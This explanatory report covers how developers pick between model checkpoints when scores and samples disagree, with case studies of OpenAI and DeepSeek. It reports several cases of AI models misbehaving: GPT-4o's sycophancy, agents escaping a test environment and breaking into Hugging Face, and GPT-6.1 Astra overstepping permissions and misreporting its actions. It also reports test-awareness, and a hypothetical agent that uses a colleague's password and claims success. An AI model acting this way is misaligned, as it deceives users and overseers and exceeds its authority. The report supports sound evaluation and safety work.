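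An agent that writes its own prompts can search more widely. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that has ten turns to question both models, can take five samples at a time from each, and must start by assuming the models are identical. It found that Gemini 3 Flash, when asked for a story about a "brave" member of some profession, always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne. The agent seldom reported a difference when both models were the same. It was better at identifying a behaviour than at working out when the behaviour occurred, and it too missed the assumption about women. Google DeepMind suggests using such agents on release candidates. Because the agent chooses prompts that bring out a difference, a developer would still have to count how often that difference appears in ordinary use.

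Other tools compare models' word predictions or internal features rather than the text they write. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds specific contexts in which one model predicts words better than another, such as "were" in "if you were". These differences are hidden in an average loss. Anthropic has a tool that compares the internal features of models with different designs, but cautions that one comparison can produce thousands of features.

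### Criteria that change during reading

Writing a definition before reading any outputs is hard. Shankar and colleagues found that people needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which they call "criteria drift". Participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs in which most entries were proper nouns.

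Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One gave bad grades to outputs that no longer seemed bad, just to stay consistent. The study was small, with one task and sessions of about an hour, but the problem is likely to affect anyone who reads a long series of answers.

Drift in a reader's standard can make identical checkpoints appear to differ. Suppose a reader grades 100 answers from the old checkpoint and then 100 from the new one, becoming more lenient along the way. If the reader fails 20% of answers under the stricter standard and 10% under the more lenient one, the new checkpoint will seem to fail half as often, even if the two are identical. Grading the answers in random order spreads the drift over both checkpoints.

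It also helps to settle the definition on a practice set of answers from both checkpoints before grading fresh ones. If a new fault turns up later, the reader can note it as a new impression and measure it separately. The reader can also change the definition midway, as long as they regrade every earlier answer.

### When training targets the new measure

Once a developer penalises a count in training, the count can be overoptimised like any other proxy. If a company penalised only "goblin" and "gremlin", the count could fall to zero while the model kept mentioning raccoons and pigeons. An instruction like the one in Codex can have a similar effect, because it suppresses the words without changing the model's weights.

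A reward model can favour jargon as often as people do and still disagree with them about which jargon-heavy answers are better. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tried to repair their reward models. They added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always the rejected one. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured such answers fell by half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. But the models still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of individual pairs, down from 39.4%.

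A separate measure, kept out of training, can reveal such failures. For the creature words, a program could use the word list to filter the training data. People who don't know the list could then count strained metaphors of any kind in the model's new answers.

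## What have developers done when scores and samples disagreed?

Developers rarely publish what they did when a model's scores supported one decision and its behaviour supported another. Their choices differed in three well-documented cases. OpenAI trusted good scores, launched an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. DeepSeek accepted a small loss in accuracy to make a model's reasoning readable. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave up less easily on hard tasks but did worse on tests of its conduct.

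| Model | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good offline tests and a good A/B test | Some testers felt it was slightly off | Launch | OpenAI restored the old version within days |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | Large gains in correctness | Reasoning that mixed languages and read poorly | Train a more readable successor | The successor scored higher on 15 of 21 measures |
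| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More persistence on hard tasks | Overstepped its permissions and misreported its actions | Cancel the release | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later |

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear by Sunday that something was wrong. The company changed the model's system message that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

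The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users, many of whom now asked ChatGPT for personal advice.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these subjective remarks against the good results, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

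No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The good scores were therefore no evidence that the model gave honest advice to someone who wanted approval.

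### How the thumbs-up signal changed the reward

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a plan to leave a job without any savings. The main reward gives a frank answer 3 points and an approving answer 2, while the thumbs-up reward gives the frank answer 1 and the approving answer 3. If the thumbs-up reward makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 2.6 to 2.2. At 40%, the approving answer scores higher, 2.4 to 2.2. Training then makes the approving answer more likely, even though the main reward still scores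 the frank answer higher.

Lambert attributes the episode partly to ordinary overoptimisation, because reinforcement learning tends to raise whichever of several rewards is easiest to raise. He also relays researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer, as happens with thumbs-up ratings. A separate labeller has no stake in the plan to leave the job and may find it easier to prefer the frank answer.

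### Why the A/B test missed the harm

In its A/B tests, OpenAI records thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the updated model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so high ratings of the same kind were weak evidence that it had improved. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the advice was good. A short test would also miss any harm that users recognised only later.

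Averages can hide harm even when users notice it. Suppose 1% of conversations concern a personal crisis, and the thumbs-up rate in those falls from 4% to 2%. If the rate in all other conversations rises from 4% to 4.2%, the overall rate still rises to about 4.18%.

The length of the test can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI recognised the problem within three days of starting the full release. By then far more people were using the model, and they could describe what bothered them in their own words, which a rating button doesn't allow.

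### Whether the testers' unease should have stopped the launch

OpenAI has since described the launch as "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the spot checks.

There is also a reasonable case for being wary of qualitative judgement. Lambert points out that relying on it feels risky and that models which feel odd are common. Many programmers thought Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because it behaved strangely, but he considers its faults minor. The GPT-4o testers also missed that model's sycophancy. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

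A company that blocked every update its testers felt uneasy about could block many sound ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and 30 of the 95 sound ones. The company would block 34 updates, 30 of them sound.

But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days instead of launching it at once or abandoning it. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its testers had noticed that the tone had changed. If they had spent those days asking the model to approve of bad plans, they might have identified the specific fault behind their unease. The update mainly changed the model's personality, so a short delay would probably have done little harm.

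After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and might let volunteers try some models before release.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixed languages

DeepSeek had a different problem, because its model's score was accurate but did not measure something readers cared about. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2025; published in *Nature*, September 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to placing the reasoning and answer inside the required markers.

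During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It wrote longer and longer reasoning before each answer and began to go back over its steps. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The researchers think the switching may have occurred because the starting model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. A correct answer received the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in, so the reward did not discourage switching.

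R1-Zero had become much better at maths, so this was not overoptimisation, and its muddled reasoning was not a sign of wrong answers. The language mixing made no difference to someone who wanted only the final number, but it prevented a student from following the solution.

DeepSeek kept the method and trained a more readable model, R1, from the same starting point. The table shows R1-Zero and the intermediate checkpoints from R1's training. CNMO is another maths competition, GPQA tests science, IFEval tests instruction following, and the last column gives a length-controlled win rate.

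| Checkpoint | AIME | CNMO | GPQA | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1, after SFT on readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2, after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3, after SFT on reasoning and general writing | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

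Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the small number of readable training examples, which was only in the thousands. DeepSeek kept training, and R1 ended slightly ahead of R1-Zero on AIME but still 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 behind on GPQA. The table can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to making the output readable, because each training stage changed several things at once.

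To reduce language mixing, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. A piece of English reasoning with 40 Chinese words out of 400 would get 0.9. They tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, where maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. They accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. The reward measures only which language the words are in, so reasoning written entirely in English can get the full reward and still be impossible to follow.

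DeepSeek was much more cautious about preference-based rewards. It used them only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because its researchers had found that training with them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward model. Over the full stage, the win rate rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 16.7 points on Arena-Hard. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may reflect the preferences of the benchmark's model judge, because DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on a language model's judgments made with Arena-Hard's prompt format.

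### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI was counting some kinds of misconduct directly. After its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks.

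OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it had got worse in both respects, according to *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (Boston 25 News, 2026). But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also describes progress on "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes difficult.

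Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. Suppose an agent is asked to update a customer database, but its password doesn't work. A lazy agent stops at the first error, while a good one looks for another permitted route or asks for access. An agent that is too persistent uses a colleague's password and reports that the update went smoothly. A test that checked only whether the database was up to date would give this last agent a perfect score.

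The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra was much more specific than the evidence against the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could name two faults, had tests for them and could compare the results with the previous version's, so it didn't have to weigh a vague impression against good scores. Outsiders can't check the decision, because the press reports give neither the failure rates nor the standard the model missed. The decision also came after weeks of news about OpenAI's agents breaking into other organisations' systems, so it doesn't show what the company would have done under less scrutiny.

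According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI rejected this version but planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the faults and reward the correct behaviour in further reinforcement learning.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. For instance, an agent that couldn't open one of three files might deliver its summary without saying so.

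Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company did not stop its successor over a decline in a similar kind of honesty. The successor's decline may have been smaller, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without GPT-6.1's figures. OpenAI seems to have accepted some decline as long as the model met a certain standard of conduct.

Tests of conduct can mislead too, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz therefore argues that OpenAI is losing ground if a new model's scores are no better than the previous model's.

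### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. It also describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of development. This is good evidence that a model's bad behavior can now block a launch at OpenAI, as the company promised after it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

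There is less evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise to act on qualitative signals when the measurements look good. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on the relevant tests, so its case doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep that promise. OpenAI was also slow to act on the early signs of its later models' habit of using creature words. Clearer evidence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because its testers were uneasy about a model with good scores throughout.

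### What three public cases cannot show

These cases don't show how often testers are right when they disagree with the scores. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o decision because the launch went wrong in public. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If users had not objected, OpenAI would probably have kept the testers' remark private.

Suppose testers object to 20 updates with good scores, and the company launches them all. Two cause an outcry and 18 do no visible harm. The company publishes an explanation of the two failures, which the testers were right about. Outsiders could easily conclude that testers are nearly always right, although they foresaw a serious problem in only two of the 20 cases.

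OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, but its account describes the testers' reaction to only one of them. Their reactions to the others would help show whether "slightly off" was an unusual warning or a routine remark. OpenAI also wrote the account after the rollback, when a remark that had seemed minor before the launch was bound to look more important.

Users find the faults in a bad model after a company launches it, but if the company cancels a good model, nobody outside uses it and the mistake may never come to light. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused serious harm or very little, and because it was cancelled, the public will probably never know.

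DeepSeek had its own reason to publish, since its researchers wanted to report a successful model. They describe the mixed languages as a flaw that they went on to reduce. A team that tried to make its model more readable and lost most of its accuracy would have had less to announce. Both companies also had the money for more training, which a small developer choosing between two finished checkpoints may not have.

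## How can a conflict be diagnosed and decided?

When one checkpoint has better scores and another has better samples, a developer can narrow down the cause before deciding which evidence to trust. The checks below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort, and finding an error early can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. *Look for errors in the prompts, chat format, decoding settings and scoring code.* Every later result depends on them.
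2. *Ask whether each difference is larger than chance would produce.* If it isn't, there may be no conflict to explain.
3. *Score both checkpoints with a reward model that training didn't use.* Training has had no chance to exploit that model's particular mistakes.
4. *Compare answers of equal length.* Longer answers get higher scores from many reward models, and length is easy to measure.
5. *Read the answers where the two reward models disagree most.* Reading is slow, so it should start where a fault is most likely.
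6. *Count the suspected fault on fresh prompts.* The answers that raised the suspicion can't show how common the fault is.

### Errors that look like a conflict

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, shows how a limit on answer length can affect a score. During training on code, the model's answers were limited to 64,000 tokens, and 11% to 28% of them in each round hit that limit. The developers then doubled it. Fewer than 0.1% of answers hit the new limit, and the reward rose from 0.34 to 0.42 as training continued. Anyone comparing checkpoints from before and after such a change has to give both the same limit. Otherwise, one may score lower only because more of its answers were cut off.

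Equipment failures can also distort scores. When the same model practised tasks on a computer, some attempts ended because the test machine didn't start or the connection dropped. The developers labelled these attempts as aborted and left them out of the training calculation. Counting them as failures can make equal checkpoints score differently. If two checkpoints both succeed in 60% of the attempts that don't abort, but 10% of one's attempts abort and 2% of the other's do, they would score 54% and about 59%.

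Sometimes people can't judge the answers to the test questions. *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* (Xu, Li and Salas, 2026) compared checkpoints of a model that answers questions about images. Many of the images contained text too blurred for people to tell whether an answer was right. When the researchers repeated the comparison on different subsets of the questions, the order of two checkpoints reversed 32.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for a set of readable images.

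### A worked case

In this invented case, a company is training an assistant that comments on job applications. The reward keeps rising, but a tester complains that the newest checkpoint's comments are too effusive. The company compares that checkpoint with an earlier one on 500 prompts held out from training, and later on 300 fresh prompts.

| | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score from the training reward model | 2.1 | 2.9 |
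| Mean score from a second reward model | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Mean length | 220 tokens | 390 tokens |
| Flattering answers, 50 most disputed prompts | 1 | 7 |
| Flattering answers, 300 fresh prompts | 6 | 39 |

The developers run both checkpoints again with the same system message, temperature and length limit, and rescore some logged answers. The scores match the log, and no answer is cut off by the length limit. This rules out a change in the set-up as the reason for the higher reward.

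Next they check for noise. For both reward models, the change in score between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.2 across the 500 prompts, so the average change has a standard error of about 0.05 (1.2 / √500). The rise of 0.8 in the training model's score is far too large to be chance. The second model's fall of 0.1 could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to just above zero.

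The second reward model was trained on different people's comparisons and started from a different language model. Its result makes a broad improvement doubtful, though it doesn't prove that the answers got worse. A rise in its score wouldn't have ruled out a problem with the new checkpoint, because both reward models might give flattery too high a score.

The new answers are 77% longer on average. On the 100 prompts where the two answers differ in length by less than a tenth, the training model's score rises by only 0.4. Length, or something that tends to come with it, therefore probably explains much but not all of the gain. This comparison is rough, because prompts that didn't lead to longer answers may be unusual in other ways.

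The developers choose what to read by subtracting the second model's change in score from the training model's change on each prompt and taking the 50 prompts with the largest differences. Readers, who aren't told which checkpoint wrote which answer, flag an answer as flattering if it praises the application without naming anything good about it. They flag one answer from step 400 and seven from step 1,200. If the eight flags had fallen at random among the 100 answers, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The result is suggestive but not conclusive, and it comes from prompts chosen because the scores disagreed on them.

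On the 300 fresh prompts, the rate of flattery rises from 2% to 13%, with a 95% interval for the increase of about 7 to 15 percentage points. This rules out chance as the explanation and shows that the flattery isn't confined to the prompts where the reward models disagreed.

The company keeps step 400. The only evidence for step 1,200 is a higher score from the reward model used in training, which the second model doesn't confirm. People who ask for comments on an application need to know what is wrong with it, so flattery in about one answer in eight is a serious fault. The choice would be harder if step 1,200 had found many more mistakes in the applications.

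These checks show that step 400 is better than step 1,200 for this purpose, but not that it is the best checkpoint in the run. They also don't show that the reward for flattery caused the change. The developers could test that by editing answers and rescoring them.

### A second reward model as a monitor

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar monitor at Meta. The developers compared candidate versions by their scores from the latest reward model, and later checked the major versions with human ratings. To guard against overoptimisation, they also used a more general reward model trained on varied public preference data. They saw no sign of the scores diverging from human preferences, and suggested that regular model updates might be preventing this.

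Reading the output still revealed that the third version trained with human feedback was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. It had learned only from the best answers of the version before it, so the developers added the best answers from all earlier versions to later rounds. They say this fixed the problem but give no figures. A general reward model's mean score is unlikely to reveal such a fault, because poems make up a small share of most prompt sets.

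The Llama 2 team also changed the judge when they compared their model with ChatGPT. They expected Llama 2's lead to be smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, because their own reward models might favour a model trained to score well on them. The lead did shrink, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a more recent monitor based on user behaviour. Microsoft's developers were training a model that suggests changes while a programmer types. They collected equal numbers of recorded editing situations in which an earlier model's suggestion had been accepted, it had been rejected, or there had been no edit. A model judge receives the earlier suggestion and its outcome, then assesses the new checkpoint's suggestion for the same situation.

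The records tie the judge's verdict to something a programmer did. But the judge and the grader that supplies the training reward are both general-purpose reasoning models, so they may make the same mistakes. The monitor is therefore less independent than the later A/B tests.

A monitor also becomes less independent the more a developer uses it. If the company in the worked case keeps adjusting its reward until the second model's score rises, it is indirectly training for that score too. Setting aside some human comparisons for the final choice reduces this risk.

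### Averages, thresholds and vetoes

Once the developers trust their measurements, they still have to combine them. Suppose the company in the worked case also tests the checkpoint from step 800:

| | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score, out of 100 | 70 | 78 | 90 |
| Accuracy score, out of 100 | 80 | 79 | 78 |
| Answers without flattery | 98% | 95% | 87% |
| Advice to invent a qualification | None found | One case | None found |

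In a weighted average that gives helpfulness 50%, accuracy 30% and freedom from flattery 20%, step 1,200 scores highest, with 85.8 points against 81.7 for step 800 and 78.6 for step 400. The company could instead require an accuracy score of at least 75 and at least 90% of answers without flattery, then choose the most helpful checkpoint that passes, which is step 800. If the company also rejects any checkpoint that advises an applicant to invent a qualification, it is left with step 400.

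An average lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another. This is reasonable for two maths tests of equal importance, but here it hides the flattery. The fall from 98% to 87% lowers step 1,200's average by only 2.2 points, while its extra helpfulness adds 10. And if the helpfulness score comes from a reward model that overrates flattery, the flattery raises the average. Averaging several reward models had the same weakness in Coste's experiments.

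Minimum thresholds prevent this trade, but they make small differences near a threshold decisive. A checkpoint whose true rate is exactly at a threshold will pass about half the time. Adding thresholds also makes a good checkpoint more likely to fail one by chance. With ten independent tests that each wrongly fail a good checkpoint 5% of the time, about 40% of good checkpoints would fail at least one.

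Microsoft's Copilot developers base their threshold on change. A new model must achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant decline in any of a chosen set of measures, such as how many suggestions programmers accept. A small or noisy test rarely detects a significant decline, so a developer who measures less can pass this rule more easily. The Copilot developers therefore also check the width of the confidence intervals. They delay a release if the results are too uncertain to rule out harm, or if internal testing finds a fault they consider unacceptable.

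A veto suits a fault that no improvement can excuse. It needs a definition of the fault and the same number of test answers from every checkpoint, because a checkpoint that gets more attempts has more chances to fail. It catches only faults that somebody has already named.

The Copilot developers used internal testing to keep adding to their list of named faults. Staff noticed that the model wrote correct new lines of code but put them in the wrong place, often only one or a few lines away. Neither the benchmarks nor the A/B tests had captured this. The developers turned failures like these into 19 test cases, each with examples of good and bad responses for a model judge to use.

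The developers now run these 19 cases on a checkpoint from every 100 training steps and discard the checkpoints that do badly. The rest go through four larger benchmarks, which the developers judge by combined scores, and then through internal use, human ratings and A/B tests. If none is good enough, the developers return to an earlier stage and change the data, the training or something else. The process combines averages, thresholds and something close to a veto, and starts with the test that needs the fewest resources. Its success depends on the 19 cases, because a poor choice could remove a good checkpoint before anyone had tested it properly.

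### Ranking checkpoints by stability

Sometimes the leading checkpoints score almost the same, and the winner depends on which prompts are in the test. Xu and colleagues designed a procedure for this situation. A model judge first scores each answer separately to remove the weakest checkpoints, then ranks the answers of four to six candidates side by side. Finally, it compares the closest candidates in pairs, and people check a few cases that remain uncertain.

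To measure confidence, the researchers drew 500 to 800 items from about 2,400 many times and repeated the ranking each time. If checkpoint A beats checkpoint B in 830 of 1,000 draws, the estimated confidence that A is better is 83%. The consistency of the top-ranked checkpoint was 0.38 with separate scores, 0.82 with side-by-side ranking and 0.89 after paired comparison. Separate scores worked badly partly because good candidates received similar marks, such as 0.92 and 0.88.

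The procedure can also replace the mean score with one that penalises poor answers:

S = P50 − β × (P50 − P20) + γ × (P80 − P50)

Here P50 is the median score of a checkpoint's answers, and P20 and P80 are the scores that 20% and 80% of its answers fall below. With illustrative values of β = 1 and γ = 0.25, a checkpoint with a P20 of 0.70, a median of 0.80 and a P80 of 0.85 gets about 0.71. A checkpoint with a higher median of 0.84 but a P20 of 0.40 and a P80 of 0.95 gets only about 0.43. In the researchers' tests, ranking stability was 0.85 with this score, compared with 0.76 with the mean.

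The formula doesn't replace a veto, because a fault in one answer in 100 hardly moves P20, and the score doesn't reflect how bad the answers below P20 are.

A stable result can still be wrong. If a model judge always prefers flattering answers, every subset of prompts will produce the same wrong winner. Xu and colleagues say their full procedure agrees best with human judgement, but their tables report consistency, confidence and error rates, not agreement with people. They also tested only a model that works with images. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) tested ways of wording a prompt and found that repeated tests didn't reliably select the same winner, even when their overall rankings were similar.

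### Whether an impression should block a release

The decision is hardest when a tester objects and nobody has yet measured the fault. The main argument for listening to the tester is that tests cover only the faults their designers expected, so the tester's unease may be the only early evidence of a new one.

The main argument against letting "it feels wrong" block a release indefinitely is that nobody can check or fix such a complaint. Such a rule also gives one person's taste great power, and it may favour the old model simply because it is familiar. If the new version corrects a serious problem in the old one, waiting prolongs that problem.

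How much weight to give the remark depends on what each mistake would cost. A delay for further testing is worthwhile if

chance of a serious fault × chance that testing finds it × harm avoided > cost of the delay

In the earlier example of 100 updates, testers felt uneasy about 34, of which 4 (about 12%) had a serious fault. If extra testing always found the fault, a delay would be worthwhile whenever releasing the fault would do more than 8.5 times as much harm as waiting. If testing found the fault only half the time, the fault would have to do more than 17 times as much harm. Delaying a change in tone by a few days does little harm, so even a vague objection can justify the delay.

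The harm depends partly on whether the developer can undo the decision. Choosing a checkpoint for internal use is easy to reverse if the developer keeps the other one. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, but by then some people may have acted on the new model's advice. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies that others have downloaded, so an unexplained objection deserves more attention before a release of that kind.

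OpenAI has promised to act on qualitative signals. One way to do this is to let an objection delay the release for a fixed period, during which the tester and colleagues count how often the suspected fault appears. If the count confirms the impression, the company can weigh that specific fault or veto the release because of it. If a careful search finds nothing, the release can go ahead, preferably to a small group first, because an impression alone is a weak reason to reject a model permanently.

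### Options besides choosing one of the two

The developer may not have to accept either checkpoint. In the worked case, a checkpoint between steps 400 and 1,200 might be more helpful than the earlier one and less flattering than the later one. The Copilot developers search this way late in training. If step 400 looks promising, they may test every tenth step from 350 to 450. Testing more candidates makes selection bias worse, so the developer needs to test the winner on fresh prompts.

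Another option is to average the weights of two checkpoints:

new weights = (1 − a) × weights at step 400 + a × weights at step 1,200

With a = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its two old values. Olmo 3's developers combined two checkpoints in a similar way for their final supervised model. Averaging needs no further training, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run than either original. But behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so averaging may not halve the flattery. The developer has to test the averaged model as a new checkpoint.

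Retraining with a different reward deals with the cause more directly. Hugging Face did this after releasing SmolLM3, when it used reinforcement learning on maths problems to improve the model's short-answer mode. The reward and benchmark scores rose, and the model did solve more problems, but it no longer gave short answers. Its answers became much longer, and it began to write "Wait," and recheck its work as it did in its long reasoning mode.

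The developers added a length penalty. It is zero up to a chosen length, then falls steadily to −1 at a maximum length, and stays at −1 for anything longer. If the penalty starts at 2,500 tokens and the maximum is 3,000, an answer of 2,750 tokens loses half a point. Penalties in the 2,500 to 3,000 token range gave the best balance. The retrained model scored nearly twice as high on the AIME 2025 maths competition as the version trained only on preferences, without the extreme growth in length. But training both modes together was unstable because each needed its own penalty.

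Removing part of a reward can work better than adding a penalty. *Rufus-Air* used rubrics to train a model to follow instructions. When the rubrics included optional qualities, with about ten criteria per prompt, the model wrote long, repetitive answers to satisfy as many criteria as possible. When the rubrics listed only what an answer had to contain, the model's final answers became shorter during training.

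A reward can also be too strict. Microsoft's developers wrote 17 rules for the format of a suggested edit, but found that penalising every minor breach during reinforcement learning could make the model worse. They applied all 17 when preparing the training data and focused the reward on the serious breaches.

A retrained model needs the same checks again, because later training can undo an improvement. One training stage raised the Rufus-Air model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, from 65.6% to 67.8%. After two more stages, the finished model was back at 65.6%. The developers hadn't run the test between those stages, so they couldn't tell which one had caused the loss.

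Some faults can be fixed without changing the checkpoint. Programmers using Copilot were dismissing suggestions that they had already ignored. Microsoft's developers kept the same model but changed the editing software so that ignored suggestions didn't reappear, and dismissals per user fell by 22.4%.
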